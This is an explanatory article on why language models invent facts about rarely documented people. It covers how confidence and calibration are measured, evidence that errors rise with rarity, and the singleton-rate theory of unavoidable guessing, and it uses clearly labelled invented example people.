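# Why language models fabricate facts about sparsely documented people, and what reduces it

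## What counts as fabricating facts about a person, and as being confident?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it, a piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to find out about other people, such as what else an author wrote or where a surgeon trained. Some answers contain a specific claim that is false and unsupported by anything the model learned from. Researchers usually call such a claim a hallucination, but fabrication is a plainer name because perception isn't involved.

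Language models can fabricate facts even about people who are not obscure, such as Adam Tauman Kalai, a published computer scientist at OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year (Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007), and none had the right title or year.

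### Where a model's facts come from

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large collection of text (the corpus) through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. This procedure doesn't store facts under people's names, and the model retains a birthday only to the extent that it helps predict text.

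Pretraining produces a program that continues documents. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn this program into an assistant by showing it example conversations, scoring its answers, and adjusting it towards the answers that score well. Much of the way a chatbot answers comes from this stage, including how often it responds with "I don't know".

Some names appear far more often in a corpus than others. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted the names of entities (people, places, organisations and works) in Dolma, the openly published corpus used to train the OLMo models. The entities came from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. About two-thirds of those with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. The many rarely mentioned names are called the long tail. The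 count covered only entities with a Wikidata entry, which most living people lack, so the true tail is longer.

### Three invented people and one question

Rui Castanhal is a world-famous footballer. Henrike Osslund is a historian at a regional university, and about a dozen documents name her: a staff page, some articles and a few conference programmes. Paul Dremmick repairs lifts, and no document names him. A user asks a model for each person's birthday. The right answers are 14 May, 2 November and 9 August.

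| | Correct answer | Error with a source behind it | Fabrication | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castanhal | "14 May", which thousands of pages repeat | "15 May", from a fan site's mistake | "30 September", which no page gives | "I don't know", although the fact was there to learn |
| Osslund | "2 November", from the one page that gives it | "12 November", from a misprinted programme | "3 March", which no page gives | "I don't know", sensible if training left no usable trace |
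| Dremmick | "9 August", by luck, about once in 365 tries | Impossible, since no source exists | Any other date | "I don't know", the only answer with a basis |

Training corpora contain many mistakes, and a model that faithfully reproduces one makes an error without fabricating anything. There is no text about Dremmick to reproduce, so all the model's errors about Dremmick are fabrications. Even the lucky guess has no more basis than the wrong ones, though any marking scheme would count it as correct.

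*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes facts that a model holds but gives only for some wordings of a question from facts that people know but the model does not hold. Osslund's birthday could be either kind, and a single wrong answer or abstention does not show which.

Published "hallucination rates" rarely follow these distinctions exactly. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asks models to name a paper's authors. Its main measure adds the false names to the missing names, then divides by the number of distinct names across the true list and the model's list. Suppose Osslund wrote an article with two colleagues, and a model lists her, one of the colleagues and a stranger. One of the four distinct names is false and one is missing, so the rate is 50%, although the model invented only one name. Zhong and colleagues also scored invented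 and missing names separately and found that the two rose and fell almost together, so combining them does little harm in their data. In general, it is worth checking what a rate counts before treating it as a rate of invention.

### Three things that "confident" can mean

Suppose the model answers that Osslund's birthday is 3 March. We can interpret "How confident is that answer?" in at least three ways, and they can give quite different results.

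Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the words it produced. For a whole answer, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on what came before:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

If a model gives "3" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "March" 0.9, the answer "3 March" has probability 0.36. Long answers get small products however good they are, so researchers usually average. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the n-th root of the product, which is 0.60 here. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.65. The same answer can therefore have three different "token probabilities", and all of them measure confidence in a particular wording. A model that splits its probability between "3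 March" and "March 3" will look less sure of either wording than it is of the date.

Stated confidence is the answer a model gives, as a number or in words, when asked how sure it is (for example, "I am 80% sure"). It is easy to collect from any chatbot. But the answer is itself generated text, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the evidence available to the model.

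The third sense of confidence, the tone of an answer, is the one most users meet. Users don't usually ask for a percentage. When the model writes "Henrike Osslund's birthday is 3 March", with no "probably" or "I think", the reader takes the date as settled. To study tone, researchers have to turn hedges into numbers. Tao and colleagues had a second model score the doubt in each answer's wording. Across 80 models, this score tracked correctness better than either token probabilities or self-reported numbers. Their questions came from a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as physics and law, and were quite different from questions about a historian's birthday.

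Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. There is also no agreement on which signal performs best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. A claim that models are "confident" about little-known people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence is meant. Someone reading a chatbot's reply can see its tone but not the token probabilities.

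### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

Confidence is a fault only when accuracy doesn't match it. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus average accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence each and four are right, the gap is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points.

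The gap and the confidence can move in opposite directions. Here are invented figures for ten questions about each of three groups of people:

| People like | Average confidence | Right answers out of ten | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castanhal | 95% | 9 | 5 points |
| Osslund | 80% | 4 | 40 points |
| Dremmick | 50% | 0 | 50 points |

The model's confidence falls by almost half down the table, while the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows tenfold. In the ordinary sense of the word, the model is least confident about the people it has least information on, but its confidence about them is also furthest from its accuracy. Both descriptions fit the same thirty answers, and much of the apparent disagreement about obscure people comes from confusing the two. Other patterns are possible, such as confidence peaking at Osslund, whose name is familiar enough to prompt an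 answer but too rare for the answer to be right.

Confidence in the third sense, tone, behaves differently. If a model states everything flatly, and a reader treats each flat statement as near-certain, this kind of confidence stays constant. The gap between confidence and accuracy then grows by one point for every point of accuracy lost, without the model becoming more assertive about anyone.

A question that the model declines normally yields no confidence score, so the gap between confidence and accuracy reflects only the questions it answers. Suppose a model declined eight of the ten questions about people like Dremmick and answered two, wrongly, at 50% confidence. It would have the same 50-point gap as a model that answered all ten wrongly at that confidence, but it would have produced two false birthdays instead of ten. The gap therefore needs to be read alongside coverage, the share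 of questions that the model answers.

Studies often evaluate a model's confidence with two related measures, expected calibration error and AUROC. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so both overconfidence and underconfidence raise it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A model that reports 40% confidence on every answer and is right 40% of the time has an expected calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

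### Estimating how often a model has met a name

Counting how often a real person's name appears in the training corpus should place them on the scale from Castanhal to Dremmick. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can do this, because the corpus is secret. Raw web archives are a poor substitute, since developers filter them heavily before training. Counting names takes some effort even when the corpus is open. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models, which took 16 large computers seven days.

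So most studies use a popularity proxy, a public number that should rise and fall with training frequency. Common choices are Wikipedia page views, the number of language editions with an article on the person, search-engine hits and, for academics, citation counts. The usual test of a proxy is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's version measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rankings.

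He et al. compared one such stand-in, how often an entity appears in Wikidata's records, with the entity's count in Dolma. With both on a logarithmic scale, the correlation was weak (Pearson 0.29, Spearman 0.26). This may be partly because they counted every occurrence of every alias, so an alias that several people share inflates the count for each of them.

Mozafari and colleagues, who first used a model to remove ambiguous aliases, got a far better result for page views, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82 for people. But this figure overstates how well the proxy works, because they kept only the 200 people with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, out of 5,000. A proxy that sorted people into those two groups and ranked them at random within each would score about 0.75. The correlation was 0.56 within the 200 most-mentioned people and 0.003 within the 200 least-mentioned.

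Correlations from other checks vary in a way that fits this picture. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between popularity and frequency in the Pile, another open corpus, but few of the 525 concepts tested are obscure. The video game *Dark Souls* was among the three least popular. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), page views correlate at only about 0.35 with how often names occur in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

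*All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) compared Google hits for names and phrases with their counts in BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train the early language model BERT, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.58. Google hits correlated more strongly, at 0.65 to 0.87, with the probabilities that three models gave to the same names and phrases. Length probably accounts for part of that, because a long phrase gets both fewer exact hits and a smaller product of probabilities. The rarest quarter of the items averaged almost twelve tokens, while the most frequent quarter, typically phrases like "the film", averaged little more than one.

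Search hit counts can be badly wrong for a single obscure person. Zhong and colleagues searched for some 6,000 papers by title and author. One uncited paper, "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, returned 49.3 million results because the words match so many unrelated pages. A clean trend appeared only after they discarded the top fifth of hit counts in each citation band. Exact-text counts in open corpora could be too low instead, because a change in capitalization or punctuation was enough to miss a paper. They settled on citation counts, whose band averages rose with both of the other measures. Papers with up to four citations were nearly absent from the two open corpora they searched, and Osslund's articles would very likely be among them.

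Proxies can separate Castanhal from Osslund, but they are close to useless for ranking Osslund against another historian who appears in half as many documents. Random noise in a proxy tends to hide a real relation between frequency and error more than it creates a false one, so a study that finds a strong trend with a rough proxy may well be understating it. The noise also makes fine distinctions untrustworthy at the bottom of the scale, where sparsely documented people are.

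## Do models make more errors about people who appear less often in their training data?

When a model has to answer, it makes far more errors about rarer subjects. The evidence is more mixed when the model may decline or answer briefly. GPT-5.4, for example, gives less of the available information about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but nearly the same share of its statements is correct. Most of these studies count papers, research topics or Wikipedia entries of every kind, and few count mentions of people, so their results may not fully apply to someone like Osslund.

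### Counting the documents behind an answer

In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. They then asked the questions to two families of models whose training data is public, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned the pair, and over 55% when ten thousand did.

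Checking whether a document mentions both the subject of a question and its answer is a loose test of relevance. Kandpal and colleagues read one matched document for each of 300 questions and found that a third answered the question and another 27% held something relevant. Counting documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, works less well. Both counts track accuracy overall, but neither predicted it among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. If the same holds for Osslund, a model's chance of giving her birthday depends on pages that put her name near the date, and conference programmes without the date may not help, however many there are.

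Facts that are rare in one training corpus also tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts. If one developer's corpus barely covers someone, another developer's is therefore unlikely to cover them much better.

Studies that used popularity as a proxy for frequency in training data soon found broadly the same result. Mallen and colleagues (2023) used a question set called PopQA and found that models struggle with subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few views. According to Zhong and colleagues, Sun and colleagues' *Head-to-Tail* (2024) found models weakest on facts of medium and low popularity. Min and colleagues' FActScore (2023) tested biographies of both famous and little-known people instead of quiz questions. It splits a text into single claims and checks each one against reference documents.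 The scores in all four studies are out of date because the models they tested are several generations old.

Later work with open corpora confirms the trend, with some qualifications. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six saved stages of an OLMo model's training. Across languages, the number of times a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and this link appears early and strengthens during training. *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions by the entity they refer to instead of by matching spellings, and tests a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) every 20,000 training steps. Frequency alone did not determine which facts that model learned or forgot. When a fact appears in training and which form of the name the text uses may also matter.

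### Who wrote this paper?

The most direct recent evidence about people comes from Zhong and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote each one. They drew the papers from a collection of 1.92 million, spreading them as evenly as possible over eight disciplines and thirteen citation ranges. For papers with at most two citations, the combined rate of false and missing names was above 98% for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude.

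Averaged over the three models, the shares of false names alone were:

| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | False names among those given |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95% |
| 65–128 | 6.4% | 90% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70% |
| 4,097 or more | about 0.01% | 24% |

Models did noticeably better only on papers with more than 64 citations. Papers with 64 or fewer make up 89% of the collection, and in every citation band within that range, at least 93% of the names were false. A paper with 50 citations has more than three-quarters of the others do, yet models did hardly better on its authors than on those of an uncited paper.

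Zhong and colleagues also fitted a regression that holds the number of authors, title length, year and field constant. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of a false name (the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error) by about a third. A constant cut in odds barely changes the error rate when errors are nearly certain, so on this curve slightly better documentation does almost nothing for the least documented people. One doubling lowers an error rate of 50% to about 40%, but lowers an error rate of 98% only to about 97%.

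Errors decreased as citations increased for every model in every field. The correlation was always statistically significant, but its strength varied. The rank correlation between citations and error was around −0.5 in computer science and only −0.2 to −0.3 in materials science. Zhong and colleagues suspect that more of the materials science literature is behind paywalls or in PDFs that are hard to process. If so, a citation in materials science adds less training text than one in computer science.

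These figures come from a prompt that asked for a comma-separated list of names and offered no way to abstain, so a model had to give names even if it had no information about who wrote the paper. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them false. As Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant that can decline might give far fewer names.

A model that can't name a paper's authors may still recognize them. When GPT-4o was shown the true author list beside three lists of other researchers in the same field, it picked the right one for 79% of the least-cited papers, after a correction for guessing, and for all the papers in the most-cited group. Zhong and colleagues then made the wrong lists harder to rule out by replacing one name in the true list with a real collaborator of the first author. The figure for the least-cited papers fell to 53%, against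 about 95% for the most-cited group. Even 53% may overstate recognition, because each wrong list changes only one name. For a paper with several authors, the true list is usually the one whose names recur across the options, so a model could pick it without knowing the paper. Recognition still gets worse with rarity in both versions, but much less steeply than recall.

### Model size against topic frequency

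Larger models recall a greater number of obscure facts, and in *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's size makes up for a topic's rarity. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the catalogue OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software compared each reference with public catalogues and scored how much of it was real, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get the quality of recall, from 0 to 1.

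They fitted a curve to 16 dense models, which are models that use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

- P is the model's size in billions of parameters.
- S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text.
- 1.48 and 0.46 are the amounts that a tenfold increase in P and in S add to the sum. Because both enter as logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.
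- −5.19 sets the starting level.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. It is steepest where quality is 0.5 and nearly flat at both ends.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives a quality of 0.46 on a topic with 100,000 works and 0.18 on a topic with 100. Doubling the model's size adds about as much to the sum as making the topic ten times more common (0.45 and 0.46, respectively).

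Model size alone explains 42% of the variance across the 384 pairs of model and topic, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. That increase probably understates how much frequency matters, because the number of works on a topic is a very rough guide to how often any particular reference appears in training text. Quality rose with topic frequency for 37 of the 38 models, and the median rank correlation across all 38 was 0.55.

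The gap persists even in the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), which scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Small models make cruder errors. Across 236 references, Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for first authors, and a Smith appeared in all 24 topics.

Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded the company whose software graded the references, so he has a financial interest in its success. His co-authors checked the software against human ratings of 288 references, and it never passed a fabricated one as real. A more serious limit for this question is that the formula uses the frequency of a research topic, and a little-known historian may work on a very popular topic. The prompt also told models to provide only the list, without commentary, so this study too measures forced recall.

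### People compared with other subjects

Users ask chatbots about many people and things that Wikipedia doesn't cover. For *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (2024), Zhao, Goyal and colleagues collected the names of 7,917 people, places, products and other entities from a million real conversations, and 52% of these entities had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models wrote a paragraph about each entity, and software used FActScore's method to check the claims against pages from a web search.

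Of the five largest subject areas, 13 of the 15 models scored worst on people. The checker found support for 88% of GPT-4o's claims about people and 94% of its claims about places. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the figures were 59% and 85%. The exceptions were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, which also declined to answer more often than the other models. The score covers only the answers a model gives, so these two may have done better on people because they declined the difficult questions.

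Zhao and colleagues also compared eight models on entities with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight did worse on those without. Models with no web search also did worse on entities with rarer names. But these comparisons used a stricter score, which awards a point only if the model answers and every claim is right. A model that declined to describe Dremmick would score zero, the same as one that made up a career for him. The comparisons therefore show that models give fewer fully correct answers about obscure subjects, but not how many more claims they invent.

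Newer models also do poorly on people. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, as short statements, and then checked a sample against Wikipedia and the web. Of ten subject areas, people had the lowest overall scores for all three models compared. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 subjects in any other area. When it answered, the sources supported 82% of its statements about people, compared with 86% for events, its best area overall. For DeepSeek V3.2, they supported 35% of statements about people and 66% of those about events.

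An unsupported statement can still be true, and this matters most for people with few documents. The checking model found that 15% of DeepSeek's statements about people contradicted the evidence, hardly more than the 12% for events. However, it could neither confirm nor refute 50% of the statements about people, compared with 21% for events. Some of those statements are surely fabrications, but others may be true facts that the search missed. Zhao and colleagues reviewed claims that their own checker had marked as unsupported and found that 19% to 27%, depending on the model, were not real errors. Checkers probably make this mistake more often for someone like Osslund, because there is less text about her to check claims against.

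### Where errors do not follow popularity

Giordano and Razniewski also compared 600 subjects by popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about each. Subjects in the low group have fewer than 20 statements each, those in the middle group 20 to 49, and those in the high group 50 or more. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the evidence supports. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's statements cover.

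| Model | Measure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4's precision is only 3.5 points higher for the most popular subjects than for the least popular, and with 1,000 sampled statements per group, most of that difference could be due to chance. Its recall rises by more than 14 points. DeepSeek's precision improves only in the most popular group, and Llama 4 Scout's barely changes.

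This is evidence that rarity need not lead to a higher rate of false statements. The result differs from the authorship test largely because of what the model may do when it lacks a fact. With Zhong and colleagues' prompt, every gap in the model's knowledge leads to a wrong name. Here the model can leave the fact out, which lowers recall instead. This test's prompt even encourages omission by instructing the model to return an empty list for an unknown subject and to expect as few as five or ten facts about less popular ones.

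The result also applies only to subjects with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata, so even the low group is far better documented than Osslund. At the opposite extreme, Giordano and Razniewski tried 100 names of things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 generated 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 generated 1,944 about 43. Precision must fall to zero somewhere between the obscure end of Wikipedia and these nonexistent things, but the test includes no subjects from that range, which covers most living people.

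A second contrary result comes from medicine. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models returned did not exist. How often the models invented a code for a concept had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how common the concept is.

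However, Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in training text. Doctors often write "hypertension" but seldom put its code beside it, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that the relevant count is of documents containing both the term and the code. The correlation also seems to use raw counts, so a few very common concepts strongly influence it, and it could miss a relation that holds on a logarithmic scale. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing coding system, though it isn't obvious how that would bias this number. The study does show that familiarity with a subject doesn't prevent errors about its arbitrary details, so a model may describe Castanhal's career accurately and still make up his passport number.

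### Are rare facts simply harder?

Questions that score low on a popularity proxy might be difficult for some other reason, and the effect of that difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of rarity. In Smith and colleagues' study, for example, 1.2 million works on climate change could serve as correct references, compared with only 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Listing ten real works on the second topic is harder even for a model that has seen every work equally often in training. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count reflects both rarity and difficulty.

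The same study also checked how often other works cite the references that models got right. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Both models answered the same questions on the same topics, so the number of possible answers can't explain why the smaller model's correct references were largely limited to famous papers.

Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to test the objection that questions with few relevant documents are harder in themselves. For one of their question sets, five annotators had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. When the researchers scored one annotator against the other four, humans did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. This rules out confusing or badly worded questions as the explanation. It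 is weaker evidence about whether the facts are harder to remember, because the annotators only had to find them on a page, and articles about rare subjects are shorter.

In Zhong and colleagues' regression, citations still have an effect when the number of authors, title length, year and field are held constant, which rules out several more alternative explanations. Title length has no reliable effect. They did not measure how ambiguous a title is or how many ways an author's name can be spelled in English. Either could make little-known authors harder to recall, regardless of how often they appear in the training data. But the effect of citations is so large, and so similar across models, that these two factors are unlikely to account for most of it.

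### Changing the training data

The most convincing way to separate the effect of rarity from the effects of other factors that accompany it is to change a model's training data and train it again. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a model of 4.8 billion parameters. They grouped questions by how many relevant documents the training corpus contained, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had originally had few, both models did about equally badly.

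The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training overall. A generally weaker model would lose the most accuracy on the questions the first model answered best, which matches the observed pattern. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this in an experiment that gives a model further training on Persian text. Removing a similar amount of text left accuracy almost unchanged as long as the evidence for the facts stayed in. Removing the relevant documents therefore lowers accuracy more than removing text in general.

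The same study removed all the Persian text that names a subject from the training data, then put the name back in neutral sentences. The model then performed worse than it had with the name absent. The study suggests that the model may form a shallow picture of the name that weakens what it had learned from English, or that the repetition itself may do harm. If this also happens in ordinary pretraining, a dozen conference programmes that list Osslund and say nothing else about her could make a model less accurate about her than if the programmes were missing from its training data.

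Documents that mention both halves of a fact only partly explain whether a model knows it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) go back to a saved stage of a model's training, edit the documents that seem to carry a fact, and repeat that stretch of training. Their results support the link between such documents and a model's knowledge, but also show that current methods of finding the relevant documents do not fully account for what it knows. A model could, for example, pick up a fact from text that words it differently or from an earlier stage of training.

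Training an existing model on new documents may also do little for the people with the least documentation. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracks models through continued pretraining on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether the models learned an update was how often the entity had appeared in the original pretraining. The models learned new facts about frequent entities within a few passes, then tended to forget them. For rare entities, the gains were small and short-lived, and some facts were never learned by any model. The experiment did not vary the original frequency, so other differences between famous and obscure entities may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that publishing a few more pages about Osslund and training an existing model on them would not be enough to make the model reliable about her.

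## Why does learning to predict text produce false facts about rarely mentioned people?

A model can get Henrike Osslund's birthday wrong for several reasons. Its training text may not contain the date at all, which is enough to explain errors about people like Paul Dremmick. The text may also contain the date too few times for the model to retain it, which is probably the main reason for errors about people like Osslund. The model may instead produce a better-known person's date, or it may have retained the right date but fail to produce it when asked.

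### Why a good text predictor has to guess

A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) bases a theorem on this observation, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Their argument shows that errors would arise even if the training text contained no false statements.

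They start from an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a ready-made statement is valid. Imagine a quiz that mixes true statements, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We mark a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false answers. For a day and month of birth there are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. The theorem relates the model's score on the quiz to the errors in its own output:

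error rate in output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − V/E − δ

- V is the number of valid answers. For a birthday it is 2, because "I don't know" counts as valid alongside the right date, and V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output that does.

The factor of 2 comes from looking separately at the two ways to fail the quiz. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, so an accepted one is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the quiz.

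The other kind of quiz error is rejecting a true statement because the model gives it a low probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the quiz. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its output below the cut-off. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are only V valid answers and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E. A 15% error rate on the quiz therefore means an error rate of almost 30% in the output.

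A model that knows no birthdays can be used to check the inequality. It gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off, so it rejects everything on the quiz and gets half the answers wrong. By the inequality, the error rate of its output is at least 2 × 50% − 0.5% = 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

### The rule about facts seen once

To predict an error rate, we also need to know how often a question is about someone whose birthday the model has never read. We can estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, even though we can't count the unseen people directly. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays in random order, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The last statement is about someone new only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the list. Every statement is equally likely to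 come last, so the chance of this is 200 in 1,000. The next statement should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

Kalai and colleagues state that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They call this percentage of facts the singleton rate. The rule follows because, if questions arrive in the same proportions as statements in the text, about a fifth of them concern people whose birthday the model never read. A calibrated model answers such questions about as often as real text does, and almost all of those answers are wrong.

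The full version subtracts three corrections, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements in the training data. With a million birthday statements, the third term is almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to under 8%, even with perfect calibration. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed rate is about 18%.

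The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, the other 800 statements might all concern 40 celebrities. Then 200 of the 240 people in the text, or 83%, would have their birthday mentioned only once.

A calibrated model can still be right about the people mentioned only once, who are counted to estimate how many people are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm can reduce its error rate to almost exactly the singleton rate. Such an algorithm can memorise every date in its training data, including those that appear once, and guess the rest. Under the theorem, a calibrated model therefore cannot avoid errors about Dremmick, but it can avoid errors about Osslund, whose birthday is on one page.

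The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but a surname often indicates a country, so a model can guess birthplaces better than chance even for people it has never read about. For facts that text repeats constantly, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound doesn't predict errors, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

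### Why the bound stops at pretraining

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much total probability to outputs above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would improve its predictions, and training would normally have made that adjustment already. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, because it concerns a single cut-off rather than every level of confidence.

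A finished assistant can escape the bound by making δ large. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, but it gives that response far more often than it appears in ordinary text, so the program is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, even though its confidence could match its accuracy perfectly. Post-training can push a model in this direction, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for pretrained models. They attribute continued fabrication in assistants largely to tests that reward guessing.

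Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how well the singleton rate predicts errors. They first used simple models that choose each item from the previous one alone, and trained them on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). They varied the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100% by repeating some records more than others. As that share increased, the share of false records in the output rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the slope the singleton rate alone might suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

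They then trained four small transformers, the kind of network used in current chatbots, on invented biographies. Again, the models produced fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the biographies during training. In one model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, but early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

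Even where repetition works, it would do little to make answers about Osslund more accurate. The measure covers statements that a model generates freely, and repetition makes the model produce more statements about the repeated people. When Miao and Kearns named a person and prompted for a fact, accuracy was about the same as before the repetition.

### How many times a model needs to see a fact

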